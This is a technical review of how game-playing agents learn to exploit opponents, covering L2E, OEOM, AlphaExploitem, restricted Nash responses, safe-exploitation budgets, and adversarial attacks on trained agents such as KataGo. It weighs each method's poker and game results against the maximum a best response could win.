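Even a good exploiter gains less from each further step as it approaches a best response. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example with $c = 5$, the exploiter's average score per round against always-rock rises from 0 to 0.50 after one exact gradient step, 0.79 after two and 0.88 after three. The gains shrink because the exploiter can't earn more than 1 point per round.

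The plateau in grid soccer is a weakness only because the full method scored higher. The rescaled score doesn't show how much a best response would earn, so it isn't clear how far either version was from the maximum.

L2E's full method also levels off over training iterations in all four games that Wu and colleagues tested. Diverse and hard-to-exploit opponents may have raised the plateau, but they didn't remove it.

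### L2E against other learners in poker

Wu and colleagues compared the full method with several other learners in Leduc poker. The adaptive learners each made three gradient updates on games against the test opponent. The table shows average winnings per game.

| Learner | Random | Caller | Hand-strength player | Near-equilibrium | Sees all cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2E | 0.42 | 1.34 | 0.38 | −0.03 | −1.15 |
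| MAML | 1.27 | −0.23 | −1.42 | −0.77 | −2.93 |
| TRPO | 0.07 | −0.22 | −0.77 | −0.42 | −1.96 |
| Pretrained TRPO | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.70 | −0.61 | −1.32 |
| Explicit opponent model | 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.36 | −1.82 |
| Random play | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.68 | −0.74 | −1.90 |

TRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The ordinary version starts untrained, while the pretrained version is first trained against the same kinds of opponents as the MAML baseline. The explicit model predicts the opponent's actions from the adaptation games, and a best response to those predictions plays against the real opponent.

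L2E did better than the other methods against every opponent except the random player. Murgoci and colleagues calculated that a best response wins 1.47 chips per hand from a player who always calls and 2.38 from a random player. L2E therefore won about 91% of the maximum against the caller but only 18% against the random player, where MAML won 53%. The two papers appear to use the same scale, since random play loses 0.74 to a near-equilibrium player in one and 0.66 in the other.

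The comparison with MAML is the most informative because the two agents differ mainly in their training opponents. Some of MAML's opponents were randomly generated, which probably explains its success against the random player.

But MAML did no better than random play against any of the other four opponents, and much worse against two of them. Pretrained TRPO, which trained against similar opponents without learning to adapt, did better than MAML against all four. This could mean unsuitable opponents make learning to adapt counterproductive, or that the MAML baseline was poorly tuned. Either way, the large gap between L2E and MAML doesn't show how L2E would compare with training against a good set of hand-written opponents.

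In BigLeduc, the larger version of the game, L2E had the highest average against all four test opponents:

| Learner | Random | Caller | Raiser | Sees all cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2E | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.68 | −1.02 |
| MAML | 0.77 | 0.17 | −2.02 | −1.21 |
| TRPO | 0.19 | 0.10 | −2.22 | −1.42 |
| Pretrained TRPO | 0.36 | 0.23 | −2.03 | −1.69 |
| Explicit opponent model | 0.56 | 0.15 | −1.15 | −1.63 |
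| Random play | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2.83 | −1.88 |

Against the random player, L2E and MAML differ by much less than the reported spread of about 0.3 for each method. Against the raiser, however, L2E was the only learner that made a profit. BigLeduc allows up to six raises per round, so a learner that continues with weak hands can lose a lot to this opponent.

Wu and colleagues don't give the baselines' training budgets. In Leduc, L2E's inner loop uses 240,000 games over 300 iterations, with 40 opponents per iteration and 20 games against each. If Diverse-OSG adds four opponents per iteration and plays at least eight games per update, it uses at least another 480,000. With the same number of base-policy updates, MAML would therefore still use far fewer games in total.

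### Evolving the training opponents

*A Meta-evolutionary Learning Algorithm for Opponent Adaptation in Two-player Zero-sum Games* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces L2E's generators with an evolving population of ten opponents. The method keeps the best opponents and randomly changes others to produce different styles. The learner adapts in the same way as in L2E.

The researchers also tested a version without the evolutionary part. The results in Leduc poker were:

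| Learner | Random | Caller | Bluffer | CFR | NFSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.36 | 0.65 | 0.58 | −0.16 | 0.33 |
| Without evolution | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| MAML | 1.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 | −0.41 | 0.09 |

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) produces a near-equilibrium opponent, while the NFSP opponent comes from neural fictitious self-play. These scores aren't directly comparable with L2E's. For example, the strongest reference player in this study won only 0.66 from the caller, about half of what L2E won in the earlier study.

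Evolution improved L2E's results against all five opponents, but against the four non-random ones, the version without evolution kept between 48% and 89% of L2E's advantage over its own MAML baseline. Some of that advantage may also have come from something other than the generated opponents.

This learner won almost as much from the random player as MAML did, so training against varied styles does not necessarily cause the trouble L2E had with that opponent.

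The results were similar in limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game with fixed bet sizes. Against a loose-aggressive player, the full method won 0.34 per game, the version without evolution 0.19, and MAML 0.04. Against a random player, MAML again did slightly better than the full method, winning 2.63 to its 2.59.

### Strength and style in OEOM

Jing and colleagues compared several ways of generating opponents, keeping the pool size at 30. They removed the reward for playing well from one version of OEOM and the reward for having a recognisable style from another. They also tested hand-written opponents and opponents trained through self-play.

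Five learners trained on each pool. Four of them, including the paper's own transformer, IOM, used information about the opponent. The fifth, behavioural cloning, imitated best responses without that information. Each learner then played 900 games against opponents that changed every ten games. The tests covered training opponents and three levels of unseen opponents, from weaker to stronger, with five random seeds.

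The complete version of OEOM generally gave better results than either reduced version. In the chase and cooking games, most learners did best on average against unseen opponents when they had trained with OEOM, but the result was less consistent in the food-gathering game. These results are better evidence than L2E's ablation that playing strength and style both matter, because the reduced versions produced the same number of opponents and the effect appeared with several learners.

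Strength here means earning a lot against the rest of the population, not being hard for the learner to exploit, so the experiment doesn't test Hard-OSG's idea directly.

The self-play comparison is also uneven in how much training each opponent could build on. Jing and colleagues used the same total number of training steps as OEOM, spread across 30 separate self-play runs. If they divided the steps equally, each self-play opponent received a thirtieth of the total. OEOM divides its training among only six continuing policies and saves several versions of each, so its later opponents could build on up to a sixth of the total.

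More information about the opponent didn't always help the learner. The three opponent-modelling methods other than IOM did better than behavioural cloning during training but often did worse against unseen opponents, probably because they treated unfamiliar opponents like ones from training. IOM did better than behavioural cloning in both training and testing. Against the strongest unseen opponents in the chase, it had a clear advantage over the other learners only after training with OEOM. The benefit of a better pool of training opponents can therefore depend on the learner.

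Jing and colleagues also tested pools of 6, 12, 18, 30 and 42 opponents. IOM's performance improved steadily as the pool grew. The other learners generally improved too, but they sometimes got worse in the chase.

OEOM keeps only a fifth of the opponents it generates, so the smallest pool comes from five iterations and the largest from 35. Besides having more opponents, the larger pools took more computing power to generate and included opponents with more training.

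The learners also had less practice against each opponent in a larger pool. With 30,000 training steps spread evenly, each opponent would get 5,000 steps in a pool of six but about 700 in a pool of 42. Some learners may have got worse because they had too little practice against each opponent, not because the additional opponents were harmful.

### AlphaExploitem's opponent pools

AlphaExploitem's three opponent pools in Leduc poker contain five league players, eight deliberately flawed players and up to 25 earlier versions of the agent. The agent won about 1.0 big blinds per hand from the flawed players, while an agent that trained only against a league won about 0.5.

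Murgoci and colleagues also hid the history from the trained AlphaExploitem agent to test how much it relies on earlier hands. The table shows average winnings per hand over eight training runs. The final column gives the average of the best-response values they calculated for each opponent.

| Opponents | With history | Without history | Equilibrium strategy | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
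| Leduc, training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, held-out | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, held-out | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The agent was clearly using what it had learned during the match. In Leduc, hiding the history cut its winnings by about half against both groups. The difference grew during training as the agent learned to use the history. However, each training session lasted 100 hands, so the network almost always had a history. It may therefore do worse without one than an agent trained to play that way.

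In Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem obtained 72% of the available winnings from its training opponents and 60% from held-out opponents. In Kuhn poker, it obtained 94% and 49%. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that the agent exploits unfamiliar opponents as well as familiar ones. That is true of the amount it won in Leduc, but the held-out opponents there were easier to win from.

The equilibrium strategy also wins something from these flawed opponents without adapting. AlphaExploitem obtained about 62% of the winnings available beyond that from the Leduc training opponents, but only 45% from the held-out ones. It generalised, but less well than its raw winnings suggest.

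Some of the held-out opponents were just softer versions of training opponents, such as one that raises 75% of the time instead of 95%. Others were stranger, such as one that usually calls when its card matches the public card and usually raises when it doesn't, the reverse of normal betting.

None of the experiments removes just one opponent pool from AlphaExploitem's training. The league-only agent trains without the flawed players and the long record of earlier versions, but it also lacks the history encoder. Comparing it with another agent that lacks the encoder but trains against all three pools is better, because this shows the combined effect of the two added pools, though not the effect of each.

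The league-only agent's training collapsed in Leduc with the settings that worked for AlphaExploitem, so the researchers had to tune it separately. The agent without an encoder that trained against all three pools used AlphaExploitem's settings. Varied opponents may therefore have made training less likely to fail, but this evidence is indirect. The researchers didn't test the effect systematically, and the extra pools may also have supplied more games per update.

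### When one familiar opponent is enough

Varied opponents help less when a learner only has to beat an opponent it already knows. *MAGE* (2026) trained language-model agents to improve over repeated games of tic-tac-toe. An agent trained against one fixed opponent did slightly better against the search program MCTS-100 than an agent trained against several. However, the agent trained against several opponents reached a 100% success rate sooner against the stronger MCTS-1000.

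The mix of training opponents also mattered. An agent that trained half the time against search programs and half the time against random or predictable players had a success rate of 67.2%, compared with 57.8% for an agent that trained more often against predictable players. This supports including strong opponents, but it doesn't separate the effect of strength from the effect of variety, because changing the proportions changes both.

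*MAGE* found another effect that could look like a problem with the opponents. Its training algorithm scores each game relative to others in a group, and success fell when a group mixed different kinds of opponents. In a mixed group, a mediocre game against a weak opponent can score higher than an excellent game against a strong one. A learner may therefore need each game compared only with others against the same opponent before it can benefit from variety.

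*StarCraft+* (2025) also found that training against more varied opponents usually improved performance against the game's built-in player. In one scenario, however, agents trained only against the built-in player already won every game, which left no room for improvement, and agents trained against more varied opponents did slightly worse.

Training against opponents that are too hard can also hurt, although the evidence is weak. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trained language models to compete on mathematics problems. Models that faced gradually harder opponents scored 0.878, compared with 0.861 for those that mostly faced the opponents furthest from them in ability. The default schedule, which moved from harder to easier opponents, scored 0.865. But it ran for eight iterations and the alternatives ran for two, so the amount of training could also explain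 differences from the default. The scores also measure mathematical accuracy, not skill at exploiting opponents.

### How to separate difficulty, diversity, pool size and compute

A decisive experiment would have to change these properties one at a time. Kuhn poker is small enough that an experiment could do this exactly. Each player puts in one chip and receives one of three cards, a jack, queen or king. A player can check or bet one more chip, and the other player can call or fold in response to a bet.

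Suppose the exploiter acts first. Its opponent always bets or calls with a king, never calls with a jack and never bets with a queen after a check. Only two choices remain: the probability $b$ of bluffing with a jack after a check, and the probability $q$ of calling a bet with a queen. The exploiter's best response follows three rules:

- With a jack, bluff if $q$ is less than 1/3.
- With a queen, check, then call a bet if $b$ is greater than 1/3.
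- With a king, bet if $q$ is greater than $b$, and otherwise check to invite a bluff.

The equilibrium is at $b = q = 1/3$. Away from it, the three rules combine into six different best responses. The opponent's exploitability in this seat is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{3}\left[\frac{3}{2}\max(0,-y) + \max\left(-x,\frac{x}{2}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\max(x,y)\right]$$

where $x = b - 1/3$ and $y = q - 1/3$. This makes it possible to choose opponents that are equally exploitable but need different responses. Each opponent in this table has an exploitability of about 0.10 chips per hand:

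| Bluffs with a jack | Calls with a queen | Response with a jack | Response with a queen | Response with a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 43% | Don't bluff | Call | Check |
| 53% | 73% | Don't bluff | Call | Bet |
| 48% | 23% | Bluff | Call | Check |
| 13% | 53% | Don't bluff | Fold | Bet |
| 13% | 23% | Bluff | Fold | Bet |
| 26% | 16% | Bluff | Fold | Check |

Moving an opponent halfway towards the equilibrium halves its exploitability without changing the best response to it. A researcher could therefore vary how much the learner can win independently of how many counter-strategies it needs.

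*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already uses part of this design. In Kuhn poker, its six training opponents each come from a different region of the second player's strategy space, and its six unseen opponents come from the same regions. For other games, it generates training and test opponents at several levels of diversity. However, it does not hold difficulty, pool size and computing power constant while diversity changes.

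The main comparisons could be:

| Property | Versions to compare | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Available winnings | Exploitability of 0.10 or 0.05 | Best responses, pool size and games |
| Diversity | One best response or all six | Exploitability, pool size and games |
| Pool size | 6 or 60 opponents | Exploitability, best responses and total games |
| Learner compute | Fewer or more training games | The opponent pool |

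Hard-OSG's kind of difficulty depends on the learner, and these comparisons don't yet test it. To test it, the researcher could generate many opponents with an exploitability of 0.10, let the current base policy adapt to each, and train it on those from which it earns least. A control group would train on a random selection with the same best responses. Both groups would receive new selections as the learner improves. Running both selection methods with narrow and broad pools would show whether hard opponents still help when the pool is already diverse.

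The budget also needs to include the games used to generate or select opponents. One control group could use those games for extra practice against an ordinary pool. Pool sizes should be compared twice, once with the same total number of learner games and once with the same number of games per opponent. Otherwise, a larger pool could appear harmful just because the learner played each member less.

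The test should use held-out opponents from several generators, because testing only on familiar opponents can favour a method that generalises less well. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which studies game strategies written by language models, one method had an average win rate of 78.0% against opponents from training but only 34.2% against new ones. Another had a lower win rate against the training opponents, 74.3%, but the smallest drop against new ones.

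Each version should play the same number of test hands, unlike in the StratFormer ablations by Caen and colleagues. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, a computer can calculate a fixed policy's expected winnings exactly. An L2E-style learner could therefore adapt by playing real games, and its new policy could then be evaluated without further luck from the cards.

The results should show winnings after every adaptation step, as a share of what a best response would win from each opponent. Repeating this measurement at several points in training and over many random seeds would separate the three kinds of stability. If Wu and colleagues are right, hard opponents should mainly make improvement more reliable from step to step, while diverse opponents should mainly raise the final share. If the control group with extra practice does equally well, the benefit came from more training, not from the generated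 opponents.

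## How well trained exploiters withstand opponents that exploit them

An exploiter wins more than an equilibrium player by leaving equilibrium, but this makes the exploiter itself exploitable. The softmax policy from the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, with $c = 5$ and exact gradient steps, shows this when it adapts to an opponent who always plays rock. Each step raises the probability of paper, so the policy earns more against rock but would lose more to scissors.

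| Adaptation steps | Probability of paper | Points per round against rock | Points per round against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.50 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.79 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.88 | −0.84 |

An opponent can use this deliberately. Suppose it plays rock for 60 rounds and then scissors for 60, while the learner takes one step after every 20 rounds. The learner wins about 26 points in the first half and loses about 39 in the second, so the opponent finishes 13 points ahead. By the switch, the learner plays rock only 7% of the time, so its probability of playing rock grows slowly, and it needs three more steps before it wins more often than it loses against scissors.

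*Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* describes the same danger for learning agents in general, which can overfit to one opponent as they adapt to it and become easier to exploit.

### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, consider an exploiter that has a model of its opponent but doesn't fully trust it. They assume that the opponent follows the model $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$ with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever hurts the exploiter most. A restricted Nash response is the exploiter's equilibrium strategy in this modified game. In a two-player zero-sum game, it solves

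$$\max_{\sigma} \; p\, u(\sigma, \sigma_{\text{fix}}) + (1-p) \min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma, \sigma')$$

where $u$ is the exploiter's payoff. Setting $p$ to 1 gives an ordinary best response, and setting it to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy.

If the model is an opponent who always plays rock, there are only three cases:

| Trust in the model | Rock, paper, scissors | Points if the model is right | Worst case |
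|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ below 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| $p$ between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| $p$ above 2/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | −1 |

The middle strategy gets two thirds of the possible winnings with a third of the risk. A mixture of equilibrium play and always-paper with the same worst case wins only 0.33. The restricted response does better because it drops scissors, which loses to rock, but keeps rock as protection against scissors.

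Against a model of the milder opponent, who plays rock half the time, the middle strategy would win only 0.17 points per round, so the restricted response stays at equilibrium until $p$ exceeds 2/3.

In some games, however, a strategy that comes closer to the best response when its belief about the opponent is right risks falling short by an equal amount more when the belief is wrong. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) measures a strategy's shortfall from the best response in both cases. If the shortfall is at most $1 - \lambda$ points when the belief is right, the worst-case shortfall when it is wrong is at least $1 + \lambda$.

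Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with equal or lower exploitability wins more from the model than a restricted Nash response does. A strategy that did would also do at least as well in the second term of the formula, so its total would be higher, but the restricted Nash response already maximizes that total.

They tested the idea in two-player limit Texas Hold'em. For each of seven poker programs, they typically recorded 5 million hands, built a model in a simplified version of the game and calculated both kinds of response. They chose $p$ so that each restricted response was exploitable for about 100 millibets (thousandths of the smaller bet size) per hand. The table shows winnings in millibets per hand for four of the seven programs, but the averages cover all seven and a near-equilibrium player.

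| Program modelled | Best response against it | Best response, average | Restricted response against it | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |

The near-equilibrium player averaged 56, so the restricted responses did about as well overall and much better against their targets. The best responses were extremely brittle. A60, a weak program that loses 93 millibets per hand to the near-equilibrium player, still beat every best response built for a different program.

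Even a small error in the model considerably reduced a best response's winnings. S1239 and S1399 come from the same algorithm and differ only in how long it ran. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the best response to S1239 won. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for the restricted response to S1239. Johanson and colleagues conclude that the restriction forces a response to target general weaknesses.

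Restricted responses also helped against unfamiliar opponents. An algorithm that chose among four of them during 1,000-hand matches won more from two held-out programs than the near-equilibrium player did. The same algorithm did poorly when it chose among four best responses.

These results suggest that exploiters that learn by imitation could be trained to imitate restricted Nash responses, which a program could calculate in a game as small as Leduc poker. StratFormer's training target instead blends equilibrium play with a best response, which is closer to the inefficient mixture in the rock-paper-scissors example.

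### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response can lose up to its full exploitability in every round if the model is wrong. Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed a stricter approach in 2015, which Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain and extend. The exploiter keeps a budget $k$, which starts at 0 and changes after every round:

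$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, \tau_t) - v$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the strategy the exploiter used and $v$ is the value of the game. The opponent's true strategy is unknown, so $\tau_t$ is the strongest strategy that fits the opponent's action and private cards, as observed by the exploiter. If the action was a mistake even assuming the opponent played $\tau_t$, it counts as a gift to the exploiter and the budget grows.

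In one version of the method, the exploiter plays a best response to its model of the opponent only when that response's exploitability is no more than the budget $k$, and otherwise plays an equilibrium strategy. This keeps the budget from falling below zero. On average, the budget is also no larger than the exploiter's expected winnings above the value of the game. Over a whole match, the exploiter can therefore expect to win at least the game's value per round, whatever the opponent does.

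The guarantee is strong, but many weak opponents never give the exploiter a gift. In rock-paper-scissors, every move breaks even against an equilibrium player, so the exploiter's budget stays at zero and it never takes advantage of an opponent who always plays rock.

The exploiter can't add lucky wins to its budget either. If it plays the equilibrium strategy in the first round, it wins that round a third of the time. If it then risked that point by playing paper, an opponent who expected this would play scissors, and the exploiter would lose a third of a point on average over the match.

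The same problem affects the six Kuhn poker opponents in the previous section, which differ from equilibrium only in how often they bluff with a jack and call with a queen. An equilibrium player in the first seat bets and calls at rates that make these choices irrelevant to the opponent's expected result, so none of the six gives a gift. Calling a bet with a jack would be a gift, because that equilibrium player never bets a queen and must therefore hold the king. An exploiter has to accept some risk to win anything extra from the six.

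The original method also needs an exact equilibrium, which is infeasible to compute for full-sized no-limit Texas Hold'em. Jeary and Turrini replace $v$ with the worst-case payoff of the player's approximate equilibrium strategy, so exploiting an opponent shouldn't lower the payoff the player was already guaranteed. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly relaxes the safety requirement because even a strategy that isn't trying to exploit anyone may already be exploitable.

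*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) uses a fixed allowance $\rho$ instead of a growing budget. The exploiter may only use strategies from the set

$$S(\rho) = \{x : \min_y u(x, y) \geq v_{\text{ref}} - \rho\}$$

where $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the amount its starting strategy guarantees. This limit also applies when the exploiter is probing to learn about its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, an allowance of 1/3 would permit the strategy that plays paper two thirds of the time and rock otherwise. However, the limit applies to each strategy separately, so an opponent who knew what was coming could win up to 33 points in 100 rounds.

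### New adversaries against trained agents

All of these methods require a worst-case calculation, which is rarely possible for a neural network in a large game. Researchers instead freeze the agent, called the victim, and train a new adversary to beat it.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to exploit simulated humanoid robots in games such as a penalty shootout. The victims had trained by self-play against random old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. According to *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022), the adversaries needed only 3% as much training to exploit them. In a game where one robot must block the other's path, an adversary won by falling over and curling into a ball, which destabilised the victim. Further training against an adversary protected the victim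 from that adversary, but training a new adversary against it succeeded again. The extra training also made the victim worse against ordinary opponents.

Czempin and Gleave suspected that the victims had met too few kinds of adversary. They trained an agent against a population of opponents that were learning to beat it, then attacked the agent with new adversaries. In laser tag, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million steps. Training against populations of 20 to 80 opponents generally raised the number of steps adversaries needed, and with 80 opponents it almost doubled.

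That protection required much more training. Every opponent trained for as long as the main agent, so a population of 80 used 81 times as many training steps as the main agent alone. Adversaries that kept training still eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. But against the self-play agents, average results for the adversaries got worse after 20 million steps, apparently because the adversaries' training became unstable. Self-play agents therefore looked safer against long attacks, although their robustness varied a lot between runs.

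In a second game, a player has to work out from the other player's movements which of two landmarks is the target. Agents trained against two opponents were much more robust than self-play agents, but training against 4, 8 or 16 had no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the game has only a few broad strategies, so two opponents may be enough to cover them.

The opponents in each population differed only in their random starting weights, and nothing rewarded them for playing differently. Czempin and Gleave ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if they were as diverse as possible. Training opponents with a diversity reward like L2E's would be a natural way to test this.

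### Hardening Go programs

Go is a harder test of this kind of defence, because the victims are far stronger than any human. An adversary by Wang and colleagues won 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo, even though amateurs can beat the adversary. It gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group when KataGo fails to protect it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already applied, was to add positions from the attack to a small share of its training games. The second was to run nine rounds in which a victim learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new victim. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the vulnerability.

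All three defended programs lost to new adversaries. The table shows the victim's visits per move, a measure of how much it looks ahead. KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defence | New adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Non-ring attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
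| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the sequence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds helped: the final victim beat all eight earlier adversaries and, with more search, nearly stopped the separately trained adversary from winning. But that adversary was trained with less than 5% of the victim's training compute, and the last adversary in the sequence with 26%.

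The main weakness of the nine-round defence was that its training opponents were too similar. Each adversary started as a copy of the previous one, and all of them used some form of the ring attack. The differences between these attacks look small to a human, but the victim's defence against one often failed against the next. The training opponents were hard for the current victim, as they are meant to be in Hard-OSG, but they covered little of the range of possible attacks. Producing more of them would have required a lot of compute, because training the adversaries already took 18 times as much as training the victims.

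Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of finding varied attacks, and methods such as PSRO that might discover the ring attack without help. They also propose a victim that keeps updating while an adversary learns to beat it. An exploiter already adapts during play, but if its method of adapting stays fixed, an adversary can train against that method too, and learn tricks such as switching from rock to scissors at the right moment.

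### Opponents that change during play

Most of the generated opponents described so far follow one fixed strategy. Jing and colleagues call this a limitation of OEOM, and expect its learners to struggle against opponents who keep learning during a match. The opponents in their tests changed every ten games, but each played a fixed strategy rather than reacting to the learner. Caen and colleagues also leave opponents who change strategy mid-match to future work.

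Choosing the right response can be difficult even when the opponent doesn't change. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a chase on a 25 × 25 grid. Two pursuers, one in the air and one on the ground, try to catch an evader before it reaches a destination they don't know. Obstacles often hide the evader from view.

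The evader reasons at one of nine levels. At level 0 it follows a simple mixture of planned and random movement, and each higher level is an approximate best response to pursuers one level below. The researchers trained a pursuer policy for each evader level. When these policies were used from the start of a game against the evaders they were trained for, their win rates were 32% higher on average than those of the alternatives.

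In a real game the pursuers don't know the evader's level, so the researchers compared several ways of choosing a policy at each time step. Two classifiers estimated the level and selected the matching policy. A third method used reinforcement learning to choose whichever policy led to the most reward. It earned 11.2% more reward than the better classifier and 19.8% more than the other, although later in a game it picked the matching policy no more often than random selection.

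Kalanther and colleagues then let a classifier choose the pursuers' policies for part of the game before they revealed the evader's true level and switched to the matching policy. The later the switch, the worse the pursuers did, and after a long delay they earned less than the reinforcement-learning method. The researchers explain that each pursuer policy learned from games it had played from the beginning, so it may play badly from positions that other policies created.

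This explanation is plausible, but the delay test is weak evidence for it. With a long enough delay, the classifier controls almost the whole game, so the score must approach the classifier's own lower score even if the matching policy works perfectly after the switch. A better test would start from the same midgame positions and compare the matching policy with each of the others.

The problem should matter less in poker, where each hand starts over and an exact best response in Leduc covers every situation. In a long game such as StarCraft, an exploiter that learned only from complete games played by best responses could identify its opponent correctly and still play badly from the position it had reached.

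### What scores against fixed opponents leave unknown

Researchers often check an exploiter's safety by playing it against an equilibrium strategy. L2E and StratFormer both lost only a little in this test, and Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer's result as near-equilibrium safety. But the test doesn't show how much an opponent could win by targeting the exploiter's habits, because an equilibrium strategy doesn't adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, although no strategy is more exploitable. In poker, a small loss does show that the exploiter avoids plain mistakes.

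In Leduc poker, a program can directly measure how vulnerable a trained exploiter is by calculating the exploitability of its adapted policy after each adaptation step. For a method such as L2E, this would show how much more exploitable the learner becomes for each extra chip it wins from a weak opponent.

That figure is still calculated with the adapted policy held fixed, so it doesn't account for opponents who first influence how the exploiter adapts. A researcher could look for such opponents by training an adversary on whole matches and rewarding it for its total winnings, while the exploiter adapts as usual. The results should include how much training the adversary needed, because a failed attack may only mean that the adversary got stuck. In the Go experiments, three adversaries did relatively poorly against the victims they had trained to beat, but the last adversary in the sequence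 beat the same victims even when the victims searched deeply.
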